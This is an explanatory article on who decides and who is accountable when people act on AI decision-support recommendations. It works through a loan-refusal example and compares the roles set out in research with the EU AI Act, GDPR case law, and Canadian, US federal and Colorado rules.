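# Decision makers and end users in AI decision support: who decides, and who is accountable for acting on a model's recommendation

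## Who is involved when a person acts on a model's recommendation?

Decision support is software that informs a person's choice with a prediction, score, ranking or recommendation, but does not carry out the choice. Lenders use it to judge loan applications, doctors to narrow down a diagnosis, employers to rank job applicants, judges to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and armed forces to pick out possible targets. Several people with different powers stand between the model's output and the person it affects. The organisation using the software will usually say that a human makes the decision, but when the outcome is bad, it may be unclear which of these people decided and which of them is accountable.

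An invented example shows how these people's roles differ. Someone applies to a bank for a loan. A credit bureau, a company that collects people's borrowing records, runs its model on the applicant's record and gets a score of 540. Months earlier, the bank's risk manager had set a minimum score of 580 for loans of this kind. A loan officer opens the application, sees the score and signs the refusal.

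### From a score to a refusal

The loan example contains a prediction, a recommendation, a decision and an execution. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish between all four. They point out that a credit model scoring an applicant differs legally and in risk from a software agent that declines the application and records the refusal in the file. They offer the scheme as their own working vocabulary, not an established taxonomy, but it fits the loan well.

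A prediction is an estimate of something unknown, here how likely the applicant is to fall behind on repayments. The score expresses that estimate as one number, which does not by itself favour any course of action. Another lender with a cutoff of 500 would treat the same 540 as a reason to lend. A prediction becomes a recommendation when someone offers it as a reason for choosing one option over another. The word "decline" on the officer's screen counts, and so does a bare score if the bank shows it to an officer who has to choose. The decision is the commitment to one option by someone with the authority to make it. Execution puts the decision into effect, for example when the bank sends the letter and closes the file.

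The cutoff is the bank's choice, not a fact about the applicant or an output of the bureau's model. *Revisiting Ralph Sprague's Framework for Developing Decision Support Systems* (Watson, 2018) describes how a bank sets its rules for granting credit. The bank feeds bureau scores, account balances and repayment histories into its own statistical models. The rules then depend on economic conditions, the costs and benefits of good and bad loans, and how much risk the managers will tolerate. A manager willing to accept more risk could have chosen 530, and the applicant would have received the loan.

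Meyer (2024), in *Doing AI*, treats decision support as a series of human decisions: which decisions to support, which data to use and how to process them, and what to do with the output. People may also not use the output at all. Meyer cites a review of clinical systems in which practitioners used the support in only 34.2% of the events where they could have.

Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, describe a similar chain more formally, using public employment services as their example. Software uses a job seeker's recorded characteristics, such as age, gender and care duties, to predict, for example, the chance of finding work within three months. It then uses the prediction to recommend a treatment, perhaps a place on a training course. A caseworker reviews the recommendation and decides which treatment the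 job seeker receives. That treatment and the person's circumstances together produce an outcome. The recommended and applied treatments are separate variables, so a difference between them means that the caseworker changed something. If they match, it is impossible to tell from the two values alone whether the caseworker thought about the case or accepted the recommendation without thinking.

### One person or several

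The end user is the person who works with the system and sees its output. The decision maker is the person or body with authority to commit to an action and put it into effect. The decision subject is the person whom the decision is about. One person can be both end user and decision maker. The standard example is a doctor working alone, who types in the symptoms, reads the suggested diagnosis and then decides on a diagnosis.

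Richard, Mayag and colleagues (2020) considered this question in *What does it mean to provide decision support* while developing a diagnostic system with the hospitals of Lyon. They faced the difficulty that doctors are experts whom other people hold responsible for the diagnosis, so software that gives a finished answer risks encroaching on both their expertise and their responsibility. Many early diagnostic programs worked roughly this way, asking the physician about the patient's symptoms and returning a diagnosis. Critics nicknamed this style the "Greek Oracle", and it lost favour in the late 1980s, though Richard and colleagues think later systems partly revived it. For routine consultations, they would prefer decision support that recommends very little and instead supplies the patient data a physician needs, when it is needed, leaving the diagnosis to the physician.

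At the bank, different people hold these roles. The loan officer sees the applicant's score, but the risk manager, who may never open the applicant's file, chose the cutoff that made 540 a failing score.

### Managers and their chauffeurs

Researchers on decision support noticed this split long before machine learning was common in offices. The field took shape in the early 1970s, when Michael Scott Morton described "management decision systems." He and Anthony Gorry argued that computers could help most with "semistructured" tasks, which fell between structured tasks that a computer could handle alone and unstructured tasks that needed human judgment throughout. In semistructured tasks, the computer's calculations were meant to support the manager's judgment without replacing it.

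Managers using decision support systems were first pictured deciding alone at a terminal, though in practice other people often operated the systems for them. Peter Keen reviewed some 30 published case studies for a 1980 meeting, whose proceedings appeared as *Decision Support Systems*, edited by Fick and Sprague. He found that managers frequently used the systems "through intermediaries and chauffeurs", meaning people who operated the software for someone else. With one system for managing investment portfolios, secretaries worked the machine and managers specified the output they wanted. With a marketing system, a junior researcher with no authority to make decisions was the operator about half the time. Keen also reported that users did not feel they were using the systems to make decisions.

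Managers had other people operate computers for them partly because of attitudes at the time. Watson recalls that business people in the 1970s were proud of knowing nothing about computers, and that some announced, "I don't use computers; I have people who do that for me". The practice continued after teletypes fell out of use. When groups of managers later began to meet around shared software in "decision conferences", the technician who ran it was usually called the chauffeur. Writers on the subject came to define the decision maker as the person or group with the power to commit the organisation's resources, and the user as the person in physical contact with the system.

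Ralph Sprague's paper in the same 1980 proceedings distinguishes three kinds of decision, following Keen and Richard Hackathorn. A decision is "independent" when one person has full responsibility and authority to make it complete and ready to carry out. It is "sequential interdependent" when one person makes part of it and passes it on, and "pooled interdependent" when several people must negotiate it. The doctor working alone makes an independent decision. The loan refusal is sequential because the risk manager made part of it months ago, for every applicant at once, and the officer completed it for one. Sprague also drew implementation as a separate step after choice, much as newer writers separate execution from decision.

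A chauffeur without authority can still matter a good deal, because they affect which options the decision maker sees. Keen noted that with one map-based planning system, the chauffeur acted as teacher and translator, helping people find as many solutions as possible in the time they had.

### Strategic and practical decision makers

Tschiatschek and colleagues distinguish between the decision makers at the start and end of a sequential decision. The strategic decision maker introduces the system and chooses the algorithm to pursue a broad goal, such as lowering unemployment. The practical decision maker handles each case and has the final word on it. An employment service has many practical decision makers, spread across regions. Economists would call this a principal-agent problem, a conflict that can arise when one party acts on behalf of another but has different information and priorities.

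They put the strategic side into a formula. For each available algorithm A, the strategic decision maker computes

F(A) = g(A) + w₁ρ₁(A) + … + wₗρₗ(A)

and picks the algorithm with the highest value. Here g is the main objective, each ρ is a statistic about society that the strategic decision maker cares about (the change in unemployment among women, for instance), and each w is the weight given to that statistic. The trouble is that algorithms only recommend treatments, and caseworkers apply them. If caseworkers may depart from the recommendations as they please, the strategic decision maker has no control over the result, whichever algorithm it bought.

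Tschiatschek and colleagues prove that even when caseworkers may change only a fixed fraction of the recommendations, a strategic decision maker who ignores those changes can still pick the wrong algorithm by its own standards. The proof does not establish how common this mistake is. In their experiment, a limited number of overrides significantly affected the results, though the data came from a standard machine-learning dataset rather than records of caseworkers at work. One cautious remedy they suggest is to choose the algorithm whose worst result, across all the ways practitioners might use it, is the least bad.

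The person acting on a recommendation may also not know the organisation's goals. A caseworker who could predict perfectly who would find work would still not know whom to send on a course, because the service might want to encourage particular groups to gain qualifications as well as maximise the number of people in jobs. Similarly, a loan officer who does not know why the cutoff is 580 cannot tell which exceptions the bank would welcome.

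### The roles in explainable-AI research

Explainable AI is research on systems that can give people reasons for their outputs, so its practitioners had to ask who needs those reasons. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a large programme on the subject in 2017. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes the programme's target as an end user who depends on an AI system's decisions, recommendations or actions and therefore needs to understand its rationale. Its examples include an intelligence analyst who receives suggestions about which activity to investigate and an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle along a route. The second example goes beyond decision support, since the vehicle acts by itself. The paper defines end users by their dependence on the system and does not specify whether they have authority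 to decide anything. An analyst who chooses which findings to report, for instance, may have no say in what a commander does about them.

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) makes a distinction that DARPA's definition leaves out, and lists six roles. Creators build or own the system. Operators give it inputs and receive its outputs directly. Executors make decisions that the system informs. Decision-subjects are the people those decisions affect, data-subjects are the people whose personal data trained the model, and examiners audit or investigate. One person can hold several roles. The term "executor" can be misleading, because here it means the person who makes the decision, not the person who carries it out.

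| Setting in Tomsett and colleagues | Operator (end user) | Executor (decision maker) | Decision subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan application | Customer-facing staff | Senior staff of the lender | Applicant |
| Diagnosis or treatment advice | Medical professionals | Patient and medical professionals | Patient |
| Release on bail | Judge or other court staff | Judge | Defendant |
| Military strike or capture | Analysts | Mission commander | Target, or person identified as the target |
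| Route planning on a phone | App user | App user | App user |

The researchers discussed among themselves who the decision maker is in the medical row of the table. The doctor chooses among treatments using the system's advice, and a professional body would hold the doctor responsible. But the patient ultimately accepts or declines the treatment, or a parent or other representative does so if the patient is a child or an incapacitated adult. So our doctor working alone is the decision maker for the diagnosis, but perhaps not for the operation that follows.

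The loan row is harder to classify. Tomsett and colleagues regard the senior staff as the executors because they set the business rule, and the employee at the counter merely communicates the result. Tschiatschek and colleagues would call the same employee a practical decision maker with the final word. Either description can be right, depending on the bank. If our loan officer may approve an applicant with a score of 540 after writing down a reason, the officer has authority over the case and decides it. If the bank's software blocks every approval below 580, the officer's signature only records a decision the risk manager made months ago. An outsider cannot tell from the signed refusal whether the officer or the risk manager decided.

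### Answering for the outcome

Two organisations are also involved. The supplier builds or sells the system, and the deployer, a term from the EU's AI Act, uses it under its own authority. In the loan case, the credit bureau is the supplier and the bank is the deployer. Human oversight is the general term for arrangements that let a person monitor, question, override or stop a system.

Suppose the bureau confused two people with the same name, and the 540 belongs to a stranger. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can impose consequences. The bank might owe such an explanation to a financial regulator or an ombudsman, both of whom Tomsett and colleagues would class as examiners. Liability is the legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty for harm, and it could fall on the bank, the bureau, both or neither. Moral responsibility means deserving blame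 or praise for what one did. An officer who noticed the wrong date of birth on the credit record and signed anyway deserves some blame, regardless of how a court would rule.

These can fall on different people. A bank can compensate an applicant for an error that none of its staff could have spotted, and an officer can behave badly without owing anyone compensation. A human signature also doesn't guarantee that anyone can properly explain the decision. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that human oversight is not enough to secure accountability if the overseer sees only the end of a long process, and a loan officer looking at a three-digit score is close to that position. The officer may also fall into automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions, by following wrong advice or by missing what the machine did not flag.

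## How do laws and standards define the person who uses the system?

The EU's AI Act, Canada's rules for its federal departments and the US government's rules for its own agencies all impose duties on those who use decision support, but none defines "end user" or "decision maker". They regulate organisations, single out senior officials, or use everyday words such as "officer" and "operator" without defining them. It is easy to see where the bank in the loan example fits in such rules, but harder to see where the loan officer and the risk manager do.

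### The deployer in the EU AI Act

Article 3(4) of the Act, which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces as amended in July 2026, defines a deployer as a person, public authority, agency or other body that uses an AI system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional use. The person can be a human being (a "natural" person) or an entity such as a company (a "legal" person). A doctor who owns a practice and buys a diagnostic program for it could be a deployer. The loan officer normally isn't one, because the officer uses the scores under the bank's authority. Article 4 makes the same distinction when it requires deployers to support AI literacy among their staff and anyone else who operates AI on their behalf.

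The European Commission's 2021 draft of the Act called this party the "user". The final text uses "deployer", which is less likely to suggest an employee at a computer. "Operator" can mislead in the same way. The Act uses it as a collective term for suppliers, product manufacturers, deployers, importers, distributors and suppliers' authorised representatives. Tomsett and colleagues used it for the end user, for whom the Act has no special word.

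Treating the bank as the deployer also assumes that a bank "uses" a model when it relies on the model's scores. Article 3 does not define "using". If the bureau runs the model on its own computers and sends the bank only the score, the bank could argue that the bureau is the one using the system.

A deployer can also legally become a supplier. Under Article 25, which appears in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, this happens when a company puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose the bank buys a model that predicts which customers will open a marketing email, then uses those predictions to judge whether applicants are creditworthy. The bank would take on the supplier's duties for that system, including technical documentation and an assessment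 of whether it meets the Act's requirements. The original supplier would have to help with information and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

### The people assigned to oversight

Most of the deployer's duties concern high-risk systems, which include AI for credit assessment, employment, education and law enforcement. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight of these systems to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need (European Commission, *Article 26*).

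This provision covers individual people, but it identifies them by a task the deployer gives them. It does not require the overseer to be the person who sees each score or the person who decides each application. The bank could choose the loan officer, the risk manager or somebody else.

Article 3 defines none of the four things an overseer needs, and authority is the difficult one for the bank. Suppose its software blocks every approval for applicants with a credit score below 580. A loan officer might notice that the credit record belongs to a stranger and still be unable to approve the loan. If the bank has named this officer as its overseer, it will struggle to show that the officer has the necessary authority, however good the training was. The risk manager can change the cutoff but may never open the file, so has little chance of spotting the mistake. The bank may have to divide the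 job between them, which Article 26(2) allows because it refers to "persons" in the plural.

Article 26(3) leaves that choice with the bank. It preserves deployers' other duties under EU or national law, and their freedom to organise their own resources and activities when they put the supplier's oversight measures into practice, without adding a duty of its own. The supplier therefore has to build a system that people can oversee, as Article 14 requires, and indicate the measures for doing so, while the deployer finds the people to carry them out. If the bureau's instructions call for a manual check of scores close to the cutoff, the bank has to follow them, but it decides who does the checking.

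Article 26 rarely deals with the decision itself. One exception is that when law enforcement authorities use AI to identify people from recorded images, they may not rely solely on its output to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone. The article has no matching rule for lenders, though the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts some fully automated decisions.

Article 26(11) of the Act requires deployers to inform people that they are subject to a high-risk system of the kinds listed in Annex III, which include credit assessment. This duty applies whether the system makes decisions about them or only assists in making them. A bank that uses such a system must therefore tell loan applicants, even if an officer signs every refusal.

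The Act treats banks differently in a few places. Deployers must monitor how a high-risk system operates, but a bank meets that duty by following the internal governance rules that financial services law already imposes. Deployers must also generally keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and a bank keeps them with the records that financial law already requires. But Article 27 requires lenders, unlike most private companies, to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it to evaluate people's creditworthiness. They must notify the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, of the results. The assessment has to describe who is likely to be affected, how human oversight will work and how people can complain. It would be a good document for an outsider to request when trying to find out whether the officer or the manager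 was supposed to catch errors.

### Which EU duties already apply

None of these high-risk duties applies to the bank yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July. According to the National Law Review, the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, is 2 December 2027. The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Articles 14 and 26, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. AI embedded in regulated products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028.

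The literacy duty in Article 4 survived with small changes and already applies, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). The bank must take measures to support its staff's AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its risks. These measures must take account of the staff's experience and the people on whom the bank uses the system. The bank does not have to guarantee that any officer reaches a particular level. So in December 2026 the AI Act requires the bank to help its loan officer understand what a score of 540 means, but does not yet require it to give anyone the authority to overrule that score.

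### End users in voluntary standards

Standards bodies have come closer to defining the person who operates the system. The 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, describes end users as individuals or groups who use a system for a particular purpose, whether they are AI experts or complete beginners. The loan officer fits that description with or without the power to approve an applicant who scores 540. ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 international standard on AI terminology, uses "AI user" to mean an organisation or other entity that uses AI products or services, which fits the bank at least as well as the officer.

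Neither term requires authority to decide. Both documents are voluntary, so a company does not take on a legal duty by fitting one of their definitions.

### Canada's rules for assisting an official

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* starts with the decision, then addresses who is responsible for the system behind it. It covers technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers", in the version that AGORA's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada)* dates to April 2023. The directive binds federal departments, so it would apply to the loan example only if a department were the lender.

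According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies when a system presents an officer with an assessment, recommendation, score or summary during the decision process, even if the officer makes the final decision. The guide's examples include software that recommends approving or denying a benefit, and a chatbot that suggests a course of action to officers.

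Coverage depends on whether a system assists or replaces human judgment, and the system does not have to involve AI. The guide includes software that applies rules people developed from their own experience and discretion, but not software that only applies a clear legal requirement, such as a minimum age of 18. Suppose a federal lending programme used our bank's cutoff. A simple program that rejected everyone below 580 would probably be covered, because the risk manager used judgment to choose 580. If a regulation had fixed the number, the program that applied it probably would not be covered, although the model that produced the scores still would be. This is one of the few rules under which the risk manager's choice of cutoff, made months earlier, makes a legal difference.

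The directive defines an administrative decision as one that an authorised official makes under legal powers and that affects someone's rights, privileges or interests. But it places its main duties on someone much more senior, either the Assistant Deputy Minister responsible for the programme or another person named by the head of the department. This senior official must complete and publish an assessment of the system's likely impact, have the system tested for unintended bias, and make sure employees have enough training to review and explain what it does. The official must also arrange for people who are refused a benefit to receive an explanation.

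The directive's requirements depend on which of four impact levels a system receives in the assessment. A department may issue decisions without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV, where the effects are hard to reverse or permanent. The department also needs approval from its own head to run a level III system and from the Treasury Board to run a level IV system. Training requirements increase with the level, from none at level I to recurring courses with proof of completion at level IV. These requirements are from the 2023 version of the directive, which provides for a review every two years.

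Under the directive, a level III loan would therefore have two responsible people. A human official would have to make the final decision on the application, and the Assistant Deputy Minister would still be responsible for the system that advised the official.

### US agencies and the "principal basis" test

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, sets the US government's rules for its own agencies' use of AI. Its memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), applies its strictest requirements only to "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact when the output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests, including a person's access to credit or employment. This holds whether or not a human oversees the use. The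 memo does not apply to banks or to national security systems, but it presumes that AI is high-impact when it serves as a principal basis for deciding requests for federal loans.

The memo mentions operators and end users but defines neither. Operators must receive periodic training so that they can interpret the AI's output, act on it and manage the risks. End users should be able to give feedback on the system. A loan officer in a federal programme could be both an operator and an end user.

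The memo assigns personal accountability most clearly to the person who accepts the risk of using the system. Before an agency deploys high-impact AI, it must complete an impact assessment. A reviewer from the agency who took no part in the development looks for gaps, and the person accepting the risk receives the comments and signs. OMB wants agencies to place this responsibility at the lowest appropriate level and encourages them to choose officials who are already accountable for the programme's results. In a federal loan programme, that would probably be someone like our risk manager. The signature covers the use of the system in general, so an applicant could not learn from it who had considered their own refusal. For individual cases, the memo separately requires agencies, where appropriate, to offer prompt review by a person and a way to appeal when AI has contributed to a decision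 about someone.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they were following these practices. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply, unless its Chief AI Officer has granted a waiver. The Chief AI Officer cannot delegate the power to grant waivers. Limited pilot programmes are exempt under certain conditions.

The meaning of "principal basis" matters because a system that falls outside the definition is exempt from the minimum practices. OPM, the government's personnel agency, interpreted the term for hiring in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (August 2026). Its test is what actually supplied the justification for the decision. If software summarises an applicant's documents, and an official then reads the documents and justifies the determination from them, the summary is generally not a principal basis. If officials approve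 the software's output without independently reviewing the record, the output is a principal basis, even though a human formally approved every result. OPM is particularly careful about rejections, where an official whose written reasons merely repeat the software's output has not supplied a separate justification.

FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) accurately describes the memo as an effort to encourage adoption. OPM expects several common uses to fall outside the high-impact category, including some résumé screening. Its reasoning is stricter than that result suggests, since a nominal human check is not enough to keep a tool out of the category. However, an agency may classify a tool as low-impact on the assumption that officials will read the applications, and they may later stop reading them. OPM calls for checks on samples of the output,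 and for some uses it wants the official's independent conclusion on file. These measures would help only if someone compared the files with what the officials had read.

Canada's directive avoids this problem because it covers a summary that helps an officer determine eligibility, whether or not the officer reads the original documents. The drawback is that Canadian departments have to assess many systems that may have had little influence on anyone.

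### Where the loan officer, risk manager and bank fit

The table applies each set of rules to the loan example. The Canadian and US rows assume that a federal department or agency is the lender.

| Instrument | Word used | Person or organisation | Duties attached | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 3(4) | Deployer | Usually an organisation | Support staff AI literacy now; assign oversight, follow instructions, monitor, keep logs and inform applicants from 2 December 2027 | Bank |
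| EU AI Act, Article 26(2) | Natural persons assigned oversight | People the deployer chooses | Oversee the system; the deployer must ensure they are equipped to do it (from 2 December 2027) | Loan officer, risk manager or both |
| NIST framework | End user | Individual or group | None; voluntary | Loan officer |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | AI user | Organisation or other entity | None; voluntary | Bank, possibly the loan officer |
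| Canada's directive, 2023 version | Assistant Deputy Minister | Senior official | Impact assessment, bias testing, staff training, notice and explanations | Someone above the risk manager |
| Canada's directive, 2023 version | Authorised official | Person with legal power to decide | Make the final decision at levels III and IV | Loan officer, if given that power |
| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | Operator | Person, undefined | None directly; the agency must provide training | Loan officer |
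| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | Individual accepting the risk | Agency official | Sign the impact assessment for high-impact uses | Probably the risk manager |

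## When does a recommendation count as the decision?

Suppose two officers at the bank, Anna and Ben, each receive 100 loan applications with scores below 580, and the software lets them approve anyone. Anna refuses 98 of her applicants and Ben refuses 70 of his. Both sign every refusal. Whether the law treats those refusals as human decisions depends on where the bank operates. An EU court would ask how closely the outcomes followed the score, and a Colorado regulator would ask whether the score made any real difference. In California and the UK, what the officer did before signing matters most.

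### The credit bureau that said it decided nothing

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The article allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, when EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or when the person explicitly consents. On a literal reading, a lender could avoid the article by having an employee sign each refusal, as could a credit bureau that only supplies scores and leaves the decision to lenders.

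SCHUFA, a large German credit bureau, relied on the second of these arguments in the dispute that led to *OQ v Land Hessen*, decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union in 2023. A lender had refused a woman, OQ, a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it was calculated, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information, and that its customers made the actual decisions about contracts. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU court whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

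The Court held that producing a credit score could itself count as a decision. The GDPR does not define "decision", and Article 22 covers acts that seriously affect someone as well as acts that change their legal position, so the Court read the word broadly enough to include a calculated probability of repayment. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. On the effect on OQ, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases". Under the ruling, producing a score is therefore an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person.

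As Verfassungsblog (2023) noted, treating a score as a decision was the least obvious step, since it was already clear that Article 22 covers refusals of credit and that SCHUFA's scores came from a machine.

The Court's main reason was that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the bureau would not have to give OQ that information. The lender might have to, but lenders generally do not know how a bureau calculates its scores and so could not explain them to her.

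This is a good reason to make the bureau explain itself, but a weaker reason to say that the bureau made the decision. One can believe that SCHUFA should explain its scores and still think that the bank refused the loan. The Court had little room to separate these two questions, because the GDPR ties the right to an explanation to an automated decision.

The ruling exposed SCHUFA to more than requests for information. The Court of Justice of the European Union treats Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, so a bureau whose scores count as decisions must qualify for an exception. The only German law that might have provided one was a provision on credit scoring. The Wiesbaden court doubted that this provision was enough, partly because it regulates the use of scores and not their creation. The Court of Justice left that question to the Wiesbaden court, but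 observed that SCHUFA would be breaking the prohibition without a valid legal basis.

### How strongly is "strongly"?

Anna's record looks much like the facts in SCHUFA. She refuses almost everyone below the cutoff, so the bureau's score would probably count as an automated decision, even though she signed each refusal and had the power to approve. Ben's record is harder to classify, because the Court did not set a percentage. A judge might think that a score followed by refusal seven times out of ten still carries great weight, or that 30 approvals show that the bank makes its own decisions.

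Whether Ben draws strongly on the score also depends on how often he refuses applicants above the cutoff. If he refuses 65 of every 100 applicants who score above 580, he is a strict lender and the score hardly affects what he does. If he refuses only 5 of every 100, then falling below the cutoff raises an applicant's chance of refusal from 5% to 70%, and it would be hard to deny that he draws strongly on the score. The SCHUFA judgment mentions only what happened to people with insufficient scores. A court with a less one-sided case would need both refusal rates.

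The test also makes the bureau's legal position depend on how its customers use the score. The same score of 540 could be an automated decision when the bureau sends it to Anna's bank and only information when it goes to a lender that relies on it less. The bureau can limit how lenders use the score in its contracts, but it does not see how their officers handle files, and an applicant who has seen only one refusal knows even less.

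SCHUFA did not settle whether the bank's own refusal is also automated. The EU's data protection authorities had already addressed that question in guidelines revised in 2018. They said human involvement should be meaningful rather than token, and should come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. If Anna reads each file and agrees with the score 98 times, the refusals are her own decisions. If she clicks "refuse" whenever she sees a number below 580, the bank has probably made 98 automated decisions itself, based on scores that were already automated decisions.

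Later cases have dealt largely with explanations. In February 2025 the same EU court ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the assessor had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. Later that year Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for not properly explaining to customers who asked why its software had rejected their credit card applications. Some of the rejected applicants had good credit. Nobody at the company had reviewed the applications, so the case did not address what an officer like Anna would have to do.

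In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of a wider package of changes to EU digital law. The new wording would allow an automated decision to count as "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. This would help banks more than credit bureaus, because a credit bureau usually isn't considering a contract with the applicant. The proposal does not redefine "decision", so it would not change the main holding in SCHUFA.

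### Colorado presumes that the score mattered

Colorado's governor signed a new law on automated decisions on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It replaces a 2024 act that never took effect, and it applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027, including those about loans, jobs and housing.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies when an output "materially influences" a decision, even if the machine did not decide alone. The output must be a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people or by otherwise meaningfully altering how someone makes the decision. Incidental and clerical uses do not count, nor do tools used only to summarise or organise information for human review. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's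 *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) points out that employers have no general exception for decisions that a human reviews, and the same holds for lenders.

On paper, the bank could still argue that Anna would have refused the same 98 people without seeing their scores. The state's Department of Law made that argument harder in the rules it adopted on 19 November. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the main provisions. If a tool produces a score, rank, classification or recommendation about a person, and the deployer reviews it before or during the decision, the rules presume that it materially influenced the outcome. The deployer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the decision maker

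- independently reviewed substantial information other than the output,
- had reasonable time to do so,
- had the authority and the expertise to conduct that review, or
- reached a decision that was inconsistent with the output.

In the rules' hiring example, a manager looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. The employer cannot rebut the presumption if the manager just hires the top name on a ranked list.

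The department changed what triggers the presumption. Its October draft presumed influence only if the decision maker saw the output and the decision matched it, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026). Under the adopted wording that Staney quotes, the presumption depends on the deployer having reviewed the output, and a mismatch is listed among the evidence for rebuttal. Both of our officers therefore start in the same position. Ben's 30 approvals are useful evidence that he can disagree with the score, but one of the 70 people he refused could reply that those approvals concern other people and that in this case the score and the outcome matched.

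An output can also count without the decision maker seeing it. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) lists filtering, organising or narrowing what people consider among the uses that count. If the risk manager's cutoff removed everyone below 580 from the officers' queue, the bank would not be exempt from the law just because Anna never saw the scores.

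Business groups objected to this breadth. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, complained that Colorado's threshold was much lower than California's. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked the department to narrow the presumption to what the statute says. The complaint has some merit, because an officer who reads the whole file and then glances at the score has to prove that the glance did not matter. But if either the bank or the applicant has to produce evidence about how the officer worked, it makes sense for the bank to do it, because it has the file notes, the timestamps and the officer's other decisions, while the applicant has only a letter.

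Coverage also has milder consequences than under the GDPR. Colorado allows the decision, but the bank must tell applicants that it uses the system and, within 30 days of a refusal, describe in plain language the part the system played. A notice that the bank already sends under federal credit law is enough if it contains what Colorado requires. An August draft of the rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would also have required deployers to describe the role of any human reviewers. Its example was an employer telling a rejected candidate that the automated score had the same weight as the interviewers' scores. A similar sentence in a loan refusal would usually give the applicant more information about who decided than a signature does.

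### The second look in Colorado

An applicant whom the bank refuses can ask for "meaningful human review", which has five conditions under the Colorado General Assembly's act. The reviewer must

- have authority to approve, modify or override the decision,
- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available,
- have training in how to conduct the review,
- not default to the system's output, and
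- have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its limitations, the kinds of data that went into it and the main factors behind it.

This review happens after the refusal and does not exempt the original decision from the law. The original officer does not have to meet the five conditions. Anna could spend ten seconds on each file without breaching the conditions, but the bank could not then rebut the presumption.

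The ban on defaulting to the output is the hardest of the five to check, because the file looks the same whether or not the reviewer thought before agreeing with the score. The adopted rules help a little because, according to Staney, they bar AI from assisting in the review. They also give the bank 45 days to finish it.

The bank has to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". According to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), the factors include the possible harm to the consumer, the cost of the review and whether qualified staff are available, and a company that declines to offer a review must support its position with specific evidence. The act also lets people correct inaccurate personal data but not scores or predictions. If the 540 belongs to a stranger with the same name, the applicant can have the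 borrowing record corrected and then ask the bank to reconsider, but has no right under this law to a new score.

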